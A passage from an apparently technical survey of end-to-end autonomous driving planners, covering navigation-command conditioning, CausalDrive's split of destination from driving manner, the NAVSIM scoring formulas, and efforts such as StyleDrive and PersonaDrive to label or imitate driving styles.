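Here $\ell$ is the imitation cost. During recording, the driver pressed a button before each junction to indicate left, right or straight on. A fourth command meant "follow the road". When the policy drives, a passenger or a navigation system supplies the command.

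The researchers built two versions of the network. One takes the command as another input, which it can learn to ignore. The other has a separate output branch for each command, and the command selects the branch. They trained both on two hours of human driving in one simulated town, then tested them on 50 trips of at least a kilometre there and 50 in a second town.

| Information about the destination | Trips completed, training town | Trips completed, new town |
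|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 26% |
| Direction of the destination | 24% | 30% |
| Command as an input | 78% | 52% |
| Separate branch for each command | 88% | 64% |

The second row is surprising because that policy always had an exact arrow pointing to its destination, yet it tended to drive off the road to take a short cut. A policy evidently needs the destination in a form that relates to its next manoeuvre. The one-fifth-scale truck gave a similar result on a course with 14 junctions. The branched version missed none, and the version that took the command as an input missed 11%.

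The policy without commands looked better on one measure, driving 5.76 km between infractions in the training town compared with 2.34 km for the branched policy, because it could take the easiest way at every junction. A policy can therefore get a better driving score by ignoring where its passenger wants to go.

Commands also don't account for much of the disagreement between drivers. Codevilla and colleagues point out that a command need not contain everything the driver has in mind, and their commands specify only the next turn. They trained each branch with squared error, so when two drivers both turn right but move over at different moments, the branch still learns an average of the two.

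### One lane change with two explanations

One driver moves into the left lane to turn left, and another moves into it to overtake before going straight on. Their paths can be identical for the next few seconds. *CausalDrive* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that a policy trained on complete paths has to infer which part of each path came from the destination and which from the traffic. Its system uses a separate network for each part, with separate training targets.

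The first part is the nominal intention, meaning where the car should go, apart from how it responds to other traffic on the way. Wei and colleagues call the second part "driving style". It covers responses to the traffic in a single scene, such as following, yielding or overtaking, and has nothing to do with any driver's lasting habits, so "manner" is a less confusing word. The system combines the two parts as follows:

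$$\hat{\tau}^{N}=f(c,m,e),\qquad \delta\sim p(\delta\mid z,\hat{\tau}^{N}),\qquad \hat{\tau}=\hat{\tau}^{N}+\delta$$

Here $c$ is the navigation command, $m$ is the map, $e$ is the car's own state (including its speed) and $z$ is the surrounding traffic. The first network turns $c$, $m$ and $e$ into a single nominal path $\hat{\tau}^{N}$. The second draws a residual $\delta$, a correction to that path, and the car's plan is the sum of the two. Each path has eight positions half a second apart, so it covers four seconds.

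Wei and colleagues interpret the nominal path as a counterfactual that approximates what the car would do if every other road user disappeared and the command, the map and the car's own state stayed the same. For the driver turning left, the nominal path should already lead into the left lane, so the residual is close to zero. For the driver overtaking, the nominal path stays in the current lane, so the residual contains the whole lane change. If the command or the map distinguishes the two drivers, the two networks learn different things from the same recorded movement in each case.

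### Building a path that nobody drove

The recordings cannot supply the nominal path, because the drivers in them were responding to traffic. A program constructs it from the map instead. It collects the lanes near the car, keeps those that fit the command and the route, and chooses the starting lane $\ell_0$ by

$$\ell_0=\arg\min_{\ell}\big[\,d(x_0,\ell)+\lambda\,\Delta\psi(\psi_0,\psi_\ell)\,\big]$$

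The first term is the distance from the car's position $x_0$ to the centre of the lane. The second is the difference between the car's heading and the lane's, multiplied by a constant $\lambda$. Parallel lanes have the same heading, so only the distance matters when choosing between them. If lanes are 3.5 m wide and a car is 1 m to the left of its lane's centre, the centre of the lane to its left is 2.5 m away, so the program keeps the car in its current lane. The heading matters where lanes cross or separate.

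The program then follows the map's connections from lane to lane. Wherever a lane branches, it removes the branches that contradict the command or the route, and takes the smoothest one left:

$$\ell_{j+1}=\arg\min_{\ell\in\mathrm{Succ}(\ell_j)}\Delta\psi\big(\psi^{\mathrm{end}}_{\ell_j},\psi^{\mathrm{start}}_{\ell}\big)$$

$\mathrm{Succ}(\ell_j)$ is the set of permitted lanes that continue from lane $\ell_j$, and $\Delta\psi$ is the change in heading on entering one of them. If the command is "right" and two right-turn lanes begin at angles of 3° and 10°, the program takes the 3° lane. A driver who has to turn left soon afterwards might well prefer the 10° lane.

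Finally, the program joins the car's position to the chosen centreline with a smooth curve and adds a speed profile. The profile starts from the car's current speed and accounts for the speed limit, other traffic rules and the bends ahead.

The first network learns to predict these constructed paths. It has no map while driving, so it must recognise the lanes from cameras and lidar (a laser scanner). Wei and colleagues keep the features that describe other vehicles out of this network's planning stage. But those vehicles still appear in the images from which the system extracts its map features, so some information about traffic may reach the planning stage.

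### Choosing the manner

The second network learns from the residual, the difference between the path a person drove and the nominal path. It is a diffusion model, which generates examples by removing noise. In training, the software adds random noise to a recorded residual and the network learns to predict that noise. While the car is driving, the network starts from pure noise and removes it in two steps. Different starting noise leads to different residuals, so if some drivers followed a slow van and others overtook it, the network can propose both.

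In practice, this network receives the map features and the car's own state as well as the traffic and nominal path suggested by the equation. Its residual can also be of any size, so if the nominal path goes straight where the recorded driver turned left, the training residual contains the entire turn. The design therefore encourages a separation between destination and manner but does not enforce it.

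A third network, the ranker, then predicts the score each candidate would receive on the benchmark that Wei and colleagues use, and selects the candidate with the highest predicted score. The passenger supplies the navigation command but has no way to specify how the car drives. Whether the car follows the van or overtakes it depends on the benchmark's formula.

### NAVSIM and its driving score

That benchmark is NAVSIM, which its creators built from about 120 hours of recorded city driving. The policy sees the sensor data up to one moment and plans four seconds ahead. A simulator drives the plan through a simplified overhead view of the scene, in which all other road users repeat their recorded movements. The founding paper, *NAVSIM* (2024), combines the outcomes into the PDMS:

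$$\mathrm{PDMS}=\mathrm{NC}\cdot\mathrm{DAC}\cdot\frac{5\,\mathrm{EP}+5\,\mathrm{TTC}+2\,\mathrm{C}}{12}$$

Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2024), in *Supplementary Material for NAVSIM*, define the terms as follows:

- NC (no collision) is 1 if the car causes no collision, 0.5 if it hits a static object such as a traffic cone, and 0 otherwise.
- DAC (drivable area) is 1 if every corner of the car stays on the drivable surface, and 0 otherwise.
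- EP (progress) is the distance covered along the route, as a share of what a rule-based planner could safely cover.
- TTC (time to collision) is 0 if the car is ever within 0.9 seconds of a collision at its current speed and heading, and 1 otherwise.
- C (comfort) is 1 if measures such as acceleration stay within set limits, and 0 otherwise.

A safe, comfortable plan with 80% of the possible progress gets 11/12, or 91.7 on the usual scale of 0 to 100. If the same plan comes too close to another vehicle, it gets 50. If one corner of the car leaves the road, the plan gets 0.

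The benchmark leaves out easy scenes, in which a car continuing at constant speed would score above 80, and scenes in which the human driver scored below 80. The second filter removes every scene in which the driver caused a collision, left the road, or failed the TTC test, since failing that test caps the score at 58. Human drivers averaged 94.8 on the test set, navtest, and lost nearly all of the other 5.2 points on progress, because they covered less distance than the rule-based planner could have.

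A policy can therefore approach or exceed the human score by driving farther in four seconds than people do. *Driving on Registers* (2026) reports a system that scores 94.6 after training with extra simulated data. Its progress score is 91.6, compared with 87.5 for people, and this difference makes up for most of the points it loses by occasionally colliding or leaving the road.

The NAVSIM paper tested 151 planners in a simulator with repeated replanning, and PDMS agreed with those closed-loop results better than measures based on distance from the human path did. But the other cars in NAVSIM never react, so if a plan forces its way into a gap, the simulation cannot show that the driver behind would have had to brake. It also ignores some collisions from behind.

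Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, introduced the extended score, EPDMS. It adds driving direction (DDC) and traffic lights (TLC) to the penalties, and lane keeping (LK) to the average, and it replaces the single comfort term with two (HC and EC):

$$\mathrm{EPDMS}=\mathrm{NC}\cdot\mathrm{DAC}\cdot\mathrm{DDC}\cdot\mathrm{TLC}\cdot\frac{5\,\mathrm{EP}+5\,\mathrm{TTC}+2\,\mathrm{LK}+2\,\mathrm{HC}+2\,\mathrm{EC}}{16}$$

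Before this calculation, a filter sets the policy's score on any term except EC to 1 if the human driver scored zero on it, according to documentation from the Autoware Foundation, which develops open-source driving software. A policy can therefore leave its lane without losing lane-keeping points in a scene where the recorded driver also failed that test.

The extended benchmark can also test a policy a second time, using artificial images of positions near where its first plan would have ended. *DriveFuture* (2026) describes this two-stage test for a set of scenes called navhard. Wei and colleagues report extended scores only on navtest and give no second-stage result, so their figures don't show how well CausalDrive recovers from its own errors.

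### What CausalDrive scored

CausalDrive scores 91.2 PDMS, the same as DiffusionDriveV2, an earlier diffusion planner. On the extended score, it leads 89.5 to 87.5. The original evaluation code failed to apply the human filter, and under that code CausalDrive leads by only half a point, 86.0 to 85.5.

The ablations are more informative about the design. Wei and colleagues start from DiffusionDrive, which learns complete human paths, and add the components one at a time.

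| Version | Stays on the road (DAC) | Keeps clear of others (TTC) | PDMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 96.2 | 94.7 | 88.1 |
| Nominal path alone | 97.3 | 70.7 | 78.7 |
| Nominal path and residual | 97.5 | 95.7 | 89.9 |
| Nominal path, residual and ranker | 98.1 | 95.9 | 91.2 |

The nominal path alone stays on the road slightly better than DiffusionDrive but, as expected of a plan for an empty road, comes too close to another vehicle in 29% of scenes. Adding the residual removes nearly all of these failures. The two networks seem to specialise as intended, one in the shape of the road and the other in traffic.

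It is less clear that the nominal path itself accounts for the higher score. ResAD, another planner in the comparison, also predicts residuals, but it starts from the path the car would follow if it continued its current motion. With the same image network, ResAD scores 88.8, 1.1 points below CausalDrive without its ranker. The two systems also differ in other ways, and scores from three training runs of the same planner in the NAVSIM paper also spanned 1.1 points. A version of CausalDrive with ResAD's simpler starting path would have been a useful comparison.

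Wei and colleagues also trained on subsets of the data. With random subsets, CausalDrive did better than both DiffusionDrive planners, although its lead over DiffusionDriveV2 shrank as the amount of data grew. It did better still when they chose the scenes with the largest residuals relative to the nominal path, and they describe its performance with 20% of the demonstrations as strong. They show this result only in a plot and give no number in the text. Selecting those scenes also requires recording and mapping every scene first, so the method reduces the number of training examples but not the work of collecting them.

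Scenes with large residuals are also a harder test, because the human driver departed far from the nominal path. They include dense traffic and turns across oncoming vehicles. On these scenes, CausalDrive's extended score is 82.3, compared with 73.7 for DiffusionDrive and 72.4 for DiffusionDriveV2. Wei and colleagues attribute the wider margin to the separation of intention from style.

The individual terms suggest a more ordinary explanation. DiffusionDriveV2 scores only 32.6 on EC, which measures how smooth the plans are, while CausalDrive scores 82.4. EC has a weight of 2 out of 16, so this difference accounts for roughly half of the gap between their total scores. CausalDrive's largest advantage over DiffusionDrive is in staying on the road (92.7 against 86.7). A path built from lane centrelines would help with this even if the system had learned nothing about interaction. CausalDrive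 also scores about two points higher than each rival on keeping clear of others, but this contributes much less to the total.

### When traffic changes the destination

The factorisation assumes that other traffic affects only how a driver carries out an intention. This is often reasonable over four seconds of town driving. For example, a driver waiting to turn left will turn left whether or not they have to yield first.

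Separating destination from manner can be wrong on the approach to a motorway exit. Suppose a driver a kilometre from the exit sees the right-hand lane filling up and moves over at once. On an empty road, they would have stayed in the left lane for perhaps another twenty seconds. Removing the traffic would therefore change which lane they want to be in as well as how they get there. If the exit lane is at a standstill, they might even carry on to the next exit.

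CausalDrive can still produce the early lane change, because the residual can contain one. But a decision about reaching the exit then counts as manner, which the ranker makes using predicted PDMS. The nominal path follows the rule about the nearest permitted lane, so it keeps the car on the left until the program no longer includes that lane in the route. Wei and colleagues do not give the distance at which this happens, but their program sets it. openpilot's engineers made the same kind of choice when they wrote rules for reaching the exit on the Taco Bell drive.

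The separation also can't settle a disagreement between drivers who face the same scene with the same command. Take the hundred drivers again, of whom sixty move one lane to the right and forty stay. If the nominal path stays in lane, the residuals are 3.5 m for the sixty and 0 for the forty. If the nominal path moves over, they are 0 and −3.5 m. The two groups remain 3.5 m apart, because subtracting the same path from every recording shifts all of them equally. In general,

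$$\mathrm{Var}\big(a-f(o)\mid o\big)=\mathrm{Var}(a\mid o)$$

for any function $f$ of what the policy observes. The nominal path can make learning easier across different roads, since the second network no longer has to learn the shape of every bend. Within one scene, the diffusion model keeps the two choices apart, as other planners with several candidates do, and the ranker picks one.

Dividing the hundred drivers correctly would require more information about the destination, and NAVSIM's command provides little. Dauner and colleagues set the command from a point on the route 20 m ahead. If that point lies more than 2 m to one side, the command is "left" or "right", and otherwise it is "straight". At 30 m/s a car covers 20 m in two thirds of a second. A driver who changes lanes a kilometre before an exit will therefore normally have the command "straight", as will a driver who is overtaking.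 The program that builds the nominal paths can look up the route in the map, but the network that predicts them has only the command and the visible road as input.

Residuals can also arise without any traffic. The nominal speed reflects the speed limit, so a driver who exceeds the nominal speed on an empty motorway leaves a residual, as does one who prefers the middle lane. The second network has to account for these habits using whatever traffic is nearby. Attempts to label driving style directly have a similar difficulty separating the driver's habits from the effects of traffic.

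### Testing whether a planner follows the command

A planner can get a high PDMS while ignoring the passenger. Wu, Steiner and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Navigation Compliance Gap in End-to-end Autonomous Driving*, note that the score has no term for obeying the command. The progress term comes closest, but a car that goes straight where it should turn left still earns some credit for the distance before the turn. Each NAVSIM scene also has only one command, for the route the recorded driver took, and a planner can often guess that route from the car's lane and speed.

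Wu and colleagues therefore took 1,512 test scenes at junctions and gave the planner every command that the junction allowed, 3,531 in all. They counted a command as followed if the planned path ended on the matching route. Hydra-MDP, a planner that scores candidate paths much as CausalDrive's ranker does, had a PDMS of 91.4 on this test but failed to follow 30% of the commands. The test includes the easy original commands. If the planner followed nearly all of those, it must have failed to follow about half of the alternatives.

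They also built their own planner, NaviHydra, and trained it with and without an explicit signal for obeying the command. The signal raised PDMS only from 92.1 to 92.7 on the ordinary NAVSIM test, but it raised the share of commands obeyed on the junction test from 65% to 88%. Adding junction scenes to the training data lowered NaviHydra's PDMS at junctions from 91.4 to 88.0. Wu and colleagues accept this drop because turning is harder than going straight on, and a planner that ignores commands avoids some of that difficulty. The cloned policy without commands had appeared to drive more cleanly in Codevilla's simulated town for the same reason.

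Wei and colleagues report no test with changed commands, so CausalDrive's 91.2 doesn't show how often it would follow one. It has a better chance than most planners because its nominal path depends on the command by construction, at least in training. But even the junction test would miss the differences among the hundred drivers at the exit, because it accepts any lane that belongs to the route. A planner passes whether it moves over a kilometre early or at the last moment.

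CausalDrive's assumption suggests a more direct experiment. Researchers could change the command while keeping the traffic the same, and check whether the nominal path changes to match. They could then erase the other vehicles from the sensor data and check whether the nominal path stays the same while the residual shrinks. If erasing the vehicles changed the nominal path, the first network would be using traffic to guess the destination.

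## StyleDrive and the difficulty of telling a driver's style from the traffic

CausalDrive's passenger can tell the car where to go but not how to drive there. A driving-style input, like the one comma.ai's engineers tried for the Taco Bell drive, could add that choice. The engineers classified drivers, whereas *StyleDrive* (Hao, Jing and colleagues, 2025) classifies short clips as aggressive, normal or conservative. Its dataset has nearly 30,000 clips from OpenScene, a public collection of recordings from more than 16 drivers in the United States and Singapore.

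Labelling clips is convenient because it doesn't require knowing who was driving. But driving style is the way a person drives over time, and a clip shows a few seconds in which the road and the traffic also affect what the car does. A passenger can use the label as a setting only if it describes the driver rather than the traffic.

### How a clip gets its label

The labelling has five steps.

1. A program uses the map to assign the clip to one of eleven scene types, such as following a lane or passing a crosswalk.
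2. A vision-language model, a network that answers written questions about video, describes the traffic. The questions include whether there is a car ahead in the same lane and whether pedestrians are crossing. Hao and colleagues first trained the model further on about 268,000 examples of questions about road scenes.
3. A set of rules gives the clip a first label based on measurements such as average speed, peak acceleration and the gap to the car in front. The thresholds depend on the scene type. They come from the spread of driving in similar clips, with adjustments by experts.
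4. The vision-language model gives a second label after watching the video and reading the measurements. Its prompts include questions such as whether the car merges assertively or yields.
5. If either label is aggressive, the clip counts as aggressive. It counts as conservative only if both labels are. Every other clip is normal.

When Hao and colleagues inspected the labels, they found that the rules and the model each caught aggressive driving that the other missed, whereas the model often confused conservative with normal driving at low speed. The last step therefore treats the two extremes differently. People also reviewed borderline clips, but the paper does not report how many or how often they changed a label, so the labels have no reported error rate.

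In the published dataset, Hao and colleagues count 79.8% of clips as normal, 14.6% as aggressive and 5.5% as conservative. The shares vary widely by type of scene. Only 10.8% of the lane-following clips are labeled aggressive, compared with 37.3% of those on what the dataset calls special interior roads, such as the roads around hotels, casinos and hospitals. These roads make up 15% of the clips but account for more than a third of the aggressive labels. Drivers may really be less patient there, or the thresholds, which are supposed to allow for the type of place, may do so only partly.

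The rule for crosswalks shows how traffic can affect the label. A clip is labelled conservative if the average speed is below about 2 m/s, whatever else the driver does, and aggressive if the speed increases steadily. A driver who creeps towards a crosswalk in a queue and then sets off normally once it clears could therefore be labelled conservative in one clip and aggressive in the next. Of these two labels, only the conservative one would need to match the vision-language model's label.

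### What planners gain from the label

Hao and colleagues encode the label as three numbers, a single 1 and two 0s, and add them to the inputs of four existing planners. In DiffusionDrive, which was also CausalDrive's starting point, a small network merges these numbers with the features the planner uses to compute its path. The planners are given each clip's own label during both training and testing.

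To compare the planners, Hao and colleagues adjust NAVSIM's driving score, PDMS, to the label. The collision and road terms stay the same. A plan fails the time-to-collision term if a collision is less than 0.8 seconds away in an aggressive clip, 1.0 in a normal one or 1.2 in a conservative one. The comfort limits are 20% looser for aggressive clips and 20% tighter for conservative ones. The progress term changes most, because it now compares the planner with the person who drove:

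$$S_{\mathrm{EP}}=\max\!\left(1-1.2\left(\frac{d-d_{\mathrm{human}}}{R}\right)^{2},\;0\right)$$

Here $d$ is the distance the planner covers in four seconds, $d_{\mathrm{human}}$ is the distance the driver covered, and $R$ is a tolerance of 3 to 7 m that grows with the driver's distance. If the driver covered 30 m, $R$ is 6 m, so a planner that covers 33 m scores 0.7 and one that covers 36 m scores 0. The formula measures how closely the planner's progress matches this driver's in this clip, and it doesn't use the style label.

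| Planner | Adjusted score without the label | With the label |
|---|---|---|
| AD-MLP | 63.7 | 60.0 |
| TransFuser | 78.1 | 81.1 |
| WoTE | 79.6 | 81.4 |
| DiffusionDrive | 79.3 | 84.1 |

Three of the four planners improve. The exception is AD-MLP, which Hao and colleagues say cannot relate a style to a scene because it does not perceive its surroundings. DiffusionDrive's average distance from the human path also falls, from 1.17 to 1.00 m. Hao and colleagues treat results like these as evidence that the labels are valid.

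However, the label comes from the recorded driving, and the paper does not make clear whether the measurements include the four seconds that the planner has to predict. If they do, the label contains information about the driving to be predicted. For example, a "conservative" label on a clip in which the car hardly moves is almost a prediction that the car will stay where it is. A passenger who sets a style in advance can't supply that information.

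Hao and colleagues also tested DiffusionDrive with the same style label on every clip. It scored 83.0 with the aggressive label, 83.5 with the normal one and 83.9 with the conservative one, compared with 84.1 with the correct labels. They take the small drop as support for the labels. But only about one clip in eighteen is conservative, and the planner that always received this label still kept 4.6 of the 4.8 points gained with the correct labels. Most of the improvement therefore doesn't depend on knowing the right style for the clip. The labels may have helped during training by separating conflicting demonstrations, as navigation commands do, or the extra layers may have helped by themselves.

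The label changes how the planner drives. When every clip is labeled "conservative" instead of "aggressive", the time-to-collision score rises from 92.0 to 95.0 and the progress score falls from 84.0 to 81.4. However, it is unclear from these scores whether the planner has learned to associate "conservative" with a cautious driver or with slow traffic.

### The same gap in a jam and on an open road

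A car travelling 8 m behind another at 30 m/s on an open road has a time headway of 0.27 seconds, which is tailgating. In a jam moving at 2 m/s, the same gap is a headway of four seconds.

A rule based on distance would label both drivers aggressive. A rule based on headway would label the driver in the jam conservative, with no better justification. Everyone in that queue moves at 2 m/s with a few metres in front of them, so a habitual tailgater and a very cautious driver look much the same. The driver on the open road, by contrast, could have left 60 m and didn't. StyleDrive's rules for intersections do compare the gap with the speed, but that comparison can't reveal a preference the driver had no chance to show.

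Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Composable Driving Style for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, found that this problem particularly affects the conservative label. In the NAVSIM test scenes that StyleDrive labels conservative, the median speed was 0.45 m/s, well below walking pace, and the car was moving at less than 2 m/s in 77.5% of them. They conclude that the label mostly detects stationary scenes.

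They also checked whether the three labels separate gentle from harsh driving. The labels accounted for 0.6% of the variation in peak acceleration and 1.2% of the variation in peak braking. Grouping the same recordings by speed alone accounted for 38 to 40%. After Zheng and colleagues controlled for scene type, turning, the presence of a car in front and road type, the labels explained a further 3.7% of the variation in a combined measure of harshness. The labels explained none of the variation in closeness to other road users.

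StyleDrive deliberately uses different thresholds for different scenes, so an aggressive clip on a hotel driveway may involve less acceleration than a normal clip on a main road. That could explain why the labels predict acceleration so poorly across all scenes, but not why they add so little to the prediction once the scene is taken into account. Zheng and colleagues give no similar breakdown of speeds for the aggressive label, which covers nearly three times as many clips, so the objection is best supported for the conservative label.

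A planner trained on these labels has seen few examples of cautious driving on a clear road, where a passenger would most notice the "conservative" setting. Choosing it may therefore make the car drive as if it were in a traffic queue.

### Trained planners as drivers

If every driver faced exactly the same scenes, the traffic could not explain differences in their driving. Nobody can run this comparison with people on public roads, because real traffic never repeats. It is easy to run with planners, so Zheng and colleagues treat each trained planner as a driver. They compare sixteen drivers on NAVSIM's test set, counting the recorded human driving as one of them.

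The choice of planner explained only 0.5% of the variation in average speed, but 28% of the variation in peak acceleration and 46% of the variation in sideways jerk (the rate at which sideways acceleration changes). In these scenes, the road and traffic largely set the speed, while the planners differ in how abruptly they change speed and direction. Among scenes with data from enough planners, the paths split into two distinct groups in the sideways direction in about 7.4% of scenes and in the lengthwise direction in 13.9%.

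Zheng and colleagues then built a planner that can imitate several others. It turns the camera images, the car's state and the navigation command, together written as $x$, into a set of internal features $h_0(x)$, and a decoder generates paths from these features. This base version learned from human driving. For each of six existing planners, which act as teachers, the researchers trained a small set of additional weights that makes the base planner copy the teacher $p$, and left everything else unchanged. The additional weights change the features to $h_p(x)$. The difference is the style vector:

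$$\Delta h_p(x)=h_p(x)-h_0(x),\qquad c(x)=h_0(x)+\alpha\,\Delta h_p(x)$$

The decoder receives $c(x)$. The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the style, from 0 for the base planner to 1 for the full imitation of the teacher. The vector depends on the scene, so it can represent a teacher that brakes late at junctions and drives like the others elsewhere. To blend teachers, the researchers average their additional weights $\Delta W_p$ in chosen proportions $\beta_p$ that add up to one, and recompute the features with the result:

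$$\Delta W_\beta=\sum_p \beta_p\,\Delta W_p$$

None of this requires further training. The decoder generates sixteen paths, and a separate program selects the one with the best predicted driving score.

To measure the resulting styles, Zheng and colleagues introduce a Style Alignment Score. It leaves out paths that fail NAVSIM's safety and progress checks, then compares the rest with human driving. For each measurement $f$ and driver $d$, it takes the median over all scenes, $m_f(d)$, and computes

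$$z_f(d)=\frac{m_f(d)-m_f(\mathrm{human})}{\sigma_f},\qquad H(d)=\frac14\sum_{f}z_f(d)$$

where $\sigma_f$ is the spread of the medians across the human reference, the base planner and the six teachers. The four measurements in $H$ are peak acceleration, peak braking, forward jerk and sideways jerk. Human driving has an $H$ of zero by definition, and a positive value means harsher driving. A second part of the score, $P$, combines measures of how close the car comes to others.

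"Harshness" is a more accurate name for $H$ than "assertiveness", the paper's usual term. A driver can claim a gap firmly but smoothly, and a planner can get a high $H$ just because its paths are jagged. DiffusionDriveV2, the teacher with the highest $H$, also had by far the worst smoothness score in the comparison with CausalDrive.

The table gives the results for the harshest and the gentlest style.

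| Strength α | DiffusionDriveV2 style: H | PDMS | GTRS style: H | PDMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.47 | 91.2 | 0.47 | 91.2 |
| 0.25 | 0.53 | 92.6 | 0.27 | 91.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 94.1 | 0.19 | 92.3 |
| 0.75 | 2.78 | 94.7 | 0.10 | 91.6 |
| 1 | 3.24 | 94.1 | 0.05 | 90.3 |

For all six styles, $H$ moves in one direction as the strength increases, so the setting works as a control, but its effect is uneven. The first quarter of the DiffusionDriveV2 setting has almost no effect, while the third quarter has a large one. Blends are also hard to predict. If the styles simply averaged, a mixture of 60% DiffusionDriveV2 and 40% GTRS would have an $H$ of about 1.96, but the measured value is 2.66.

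Following distance did not transfer. All six teachers leave more room than the human reference, but their imitations all leave less. GTRS typically keeps a minimum headway of 4.0 seconds, compared with 3.8 for the human, while the GTRS imitation keeps 2.9, the shortest of the six. A passenger who chose this style for its gentle acceleration would therefore also get the shortest headway. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge the reversal, treat $P$ as preliminary, and point out that the test scenes contain little interaction with other traffic. The program that selects the final path may contribute to the reversal, since the score it predicts rewards progress.

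### Scoring higher than the human driver

The human reference scores 94.8 PDMS (0.948 on the paper's scale). The blend of DiffusionDriveV2 and GTRS scores 95.4, the best result in the study, with an $H$ of 2.66, so it outscores the recorded drivers while driving much more harshly. The pure DiffusionDriveV2 style, whose $H$ is somewhat higher, shows roughly how large the difference is. Its median peak acceleration is 2.66 m/s², compared with 0.24 for the human reference, and its median peak braking is 2.20 m/s², compared with 0.31.

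PDMS ranks the blend above the recorded drivers, so it does not measure agreement with people, because no planner can agree with the recordings better than the recordings themselves do. Like other planners with very high scores, the blend gains points by driving farther than people do, with a progress score of 91.8. Its harshness does not lower its score because it stays within the comfort term's fixed limits. At half strength, the blend scores 95.2 with an $H$ of 0.91, so the two versions get nearly the same PDMS even though they would feel very different to someone inside the car.

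Zheng and colleagues write that strong style does not reduce safety. This holds only for the risks that PDMS measures, which do not include the danger that hard braking poses to the driver behind. StyleDrive's adjusted score would reward the extra distance less, because its progress term penalizes any departure from the human driver's progress. But its other adjustments depend on the disputed labels.

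Comparing planners on identical scenes controls for traffic, because every planner faces the same conditions. The comparison measures differences among planners, which come from their designs and training objectives rather than from driving preferences. For example, DiffusionDriveV2 uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and error towards a reward), which may have taught it to accelerate hard because doing so raised its reward. The human drivers appear only as a single set of medians, so the comparison doesn't show how they differ from one another. At full strength, even the gentlest style has an $H$ of 0.05, so none of these settings is gentler than the human reference.

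### One driver, one route and three instructions

Another way to hold the circumstances steady is to use people in a simulator and ask them to change their driving. Srewa, Iddamsetty and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaDrive*, recruited fifteen licensed, non-professional drivers for a rig with a steering wheel, pedals and three large screens. Each participant drove their own set of routes three times, in random order, with a different instruction each time:

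- Conservative: aim for 10 to 15 mph on ordinary streets and 25 to 35 mph on highways, and yield whenever possible.
- Neutral: follow traffic laws and drive safely at a reasonable speed.
- Aggressive: drive as fast as possible without crashing, for example by tailgating and cutting off merging vehicles.

The drives cover 55 routes and 21 types of scenario. The dataset has 29,777 frames, recorded a quarter of a second apart, or about two hours of driving.

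| Instruction | Mean speed | Mean speed while moving | Share of frames stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 9.8 mph | 11.5 mph | 14.6% |
| Neutral | 13.2 mph | 15.6 mph | 15.7% |
| Aggressive | 17.5 mph | 21.8 mph | 19.8% |

The participants spent the largest share of their time stopped when they drove aggressively, probably because they covered the distance between stops faster while red lights lasted just as long. A method that counts stationary clips as conservative would therefore find the highest proportion of such clips in the aggressive drives.

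Srewa and colleagues put the recordings in three databases, one for each instruction. At every step, their planner searches the chosen style's database for the two moments most similar to the current scene. It reads what the person saw and did at those moments, then plans its own path. The planner never receives a style label, so it has to take the style from the examples. Switching styles only requires searching a different database.

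They tested the planner in closed loop on 220 simulated routes that were not in the databases. On one route, where the car comes up behind a cyclist, style affects which manoeuvre the car makes as well as how firmly it makes it. With the aggressive database, the car moves into the oncoming lane and accelerates past at nearly 19 m/s. With the conservative one, it stays behind the cyclist at 1 to 3 m/s until the lane ahead is clear.

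The comparison includes SimLingo, the planner that PersonaDrive builds on, with the style named in its prompt, and a planner conditioned on labels, as in StyleDrive. The strongest competitor is *Drive My Way* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). For each style and situation, a language model sets the weights for safety, efficiency and comfort, and reinforcement learning trains the planner using those weights. The driving score in the table combines how much of each route the car completes with penalties for infractions.

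| System | Driving score: conservative / neutral / aggressive | Speed, conservative to aggressive | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimLingo with prompt | 78.2 / 78.2 / 78.6 | 7.21 to 7.66 m/s | 6% |
| StyleDrive-like | 77.0 / 76.3 / 75.7 | 6.82 to 7.23 m/s | 6% |
| Drive My Way | 82.7 / 82.0 / 79.5 | 6.18 to 7.72 m/s | 25% |
| PersonaDrive | 89.6 / 87.6 / 88.7 | 5.05 to 6.05 m/s | 20% |

PersonaDrive has the best driving score in every style, but much of that advantage seems to come from retrieving examples rather than from the human styles. A version that searched recordings of a rule-based driver with no style scored 89.0, while SimLingo without a style prompt scored 85.1, with or without extra training on the same data.

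PersonaDrive's styles differ less in speed than those of the participants it imitates. The participants drove 79% faster on average when told to drive aggressively than when told to drive conservatively, whereas the planner drives 20% faster. The routes differ, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is large. Drive My Way, which learned its styles without such instructions, varies its speed more across styles than PersonaDrive does. PersonaDrive's aggressive setting is also slower than Drive My Way's conservative one, so "aggressive" and "conservative" are meaningful only within one system.

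The recordings avoid StyleDrive's main problem because the style was fixed before anyone drove and the same person drove the same route each time. The traffic could still differ somewhat, since a faster driver reaches each junction earlier and meets different cars. A more serious limitation is that the participants may have been acting. The conservative instruction included a speed range and the aggressive one called for tailgating, so the recordings partly reflect how well people follow instructions. Tailgating in a simulator also carries no risk of injury or a fine, so someone who would never do it on a real road can do it there when asked.

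Acted driving may suit a driving-style button in a car, since pressing "aggressive" is also an instruction, and the recordings show how people drive when they receive it. The recordings are less informative about how drivers differ from one another. Srewa and colleagues report speeds only for all participants together, and nobody drove without an instruction, so the participants' usual styles are unknown. Drive My Way recorded thirty people driving naturally in the same simulator and gave them a questionnaire. Its data can show how each person normally drives, which a policy fitted to one person needs, but not how that person would drive if asked to hurry.

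## Learning one driver's preferences, and whether passengers want them

A car that drives for one of the thirty people in *Drive My Way* will soon encounter traffic that isn't in that person's recordings. It therefore needs an estimate of the person's trade-offs, such as how much time they would give up for a larger gap. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer specifies a reward and a program searches for behaviour that earns it. Inverse reinforcement learning searches for a reward that would explain observed behaviour.

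### From driving to weights

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tried this on a simulated highway. They write that they can drive competently but don't believe they could specify a reward for driving well. Instead, they listed things a driver might care about and let demonstrations determine the weights:

$$R(s)=w\cdot\phi(s),\qquad \mu(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\phi(s_t)\,\Big|\,\pi\Big]$$

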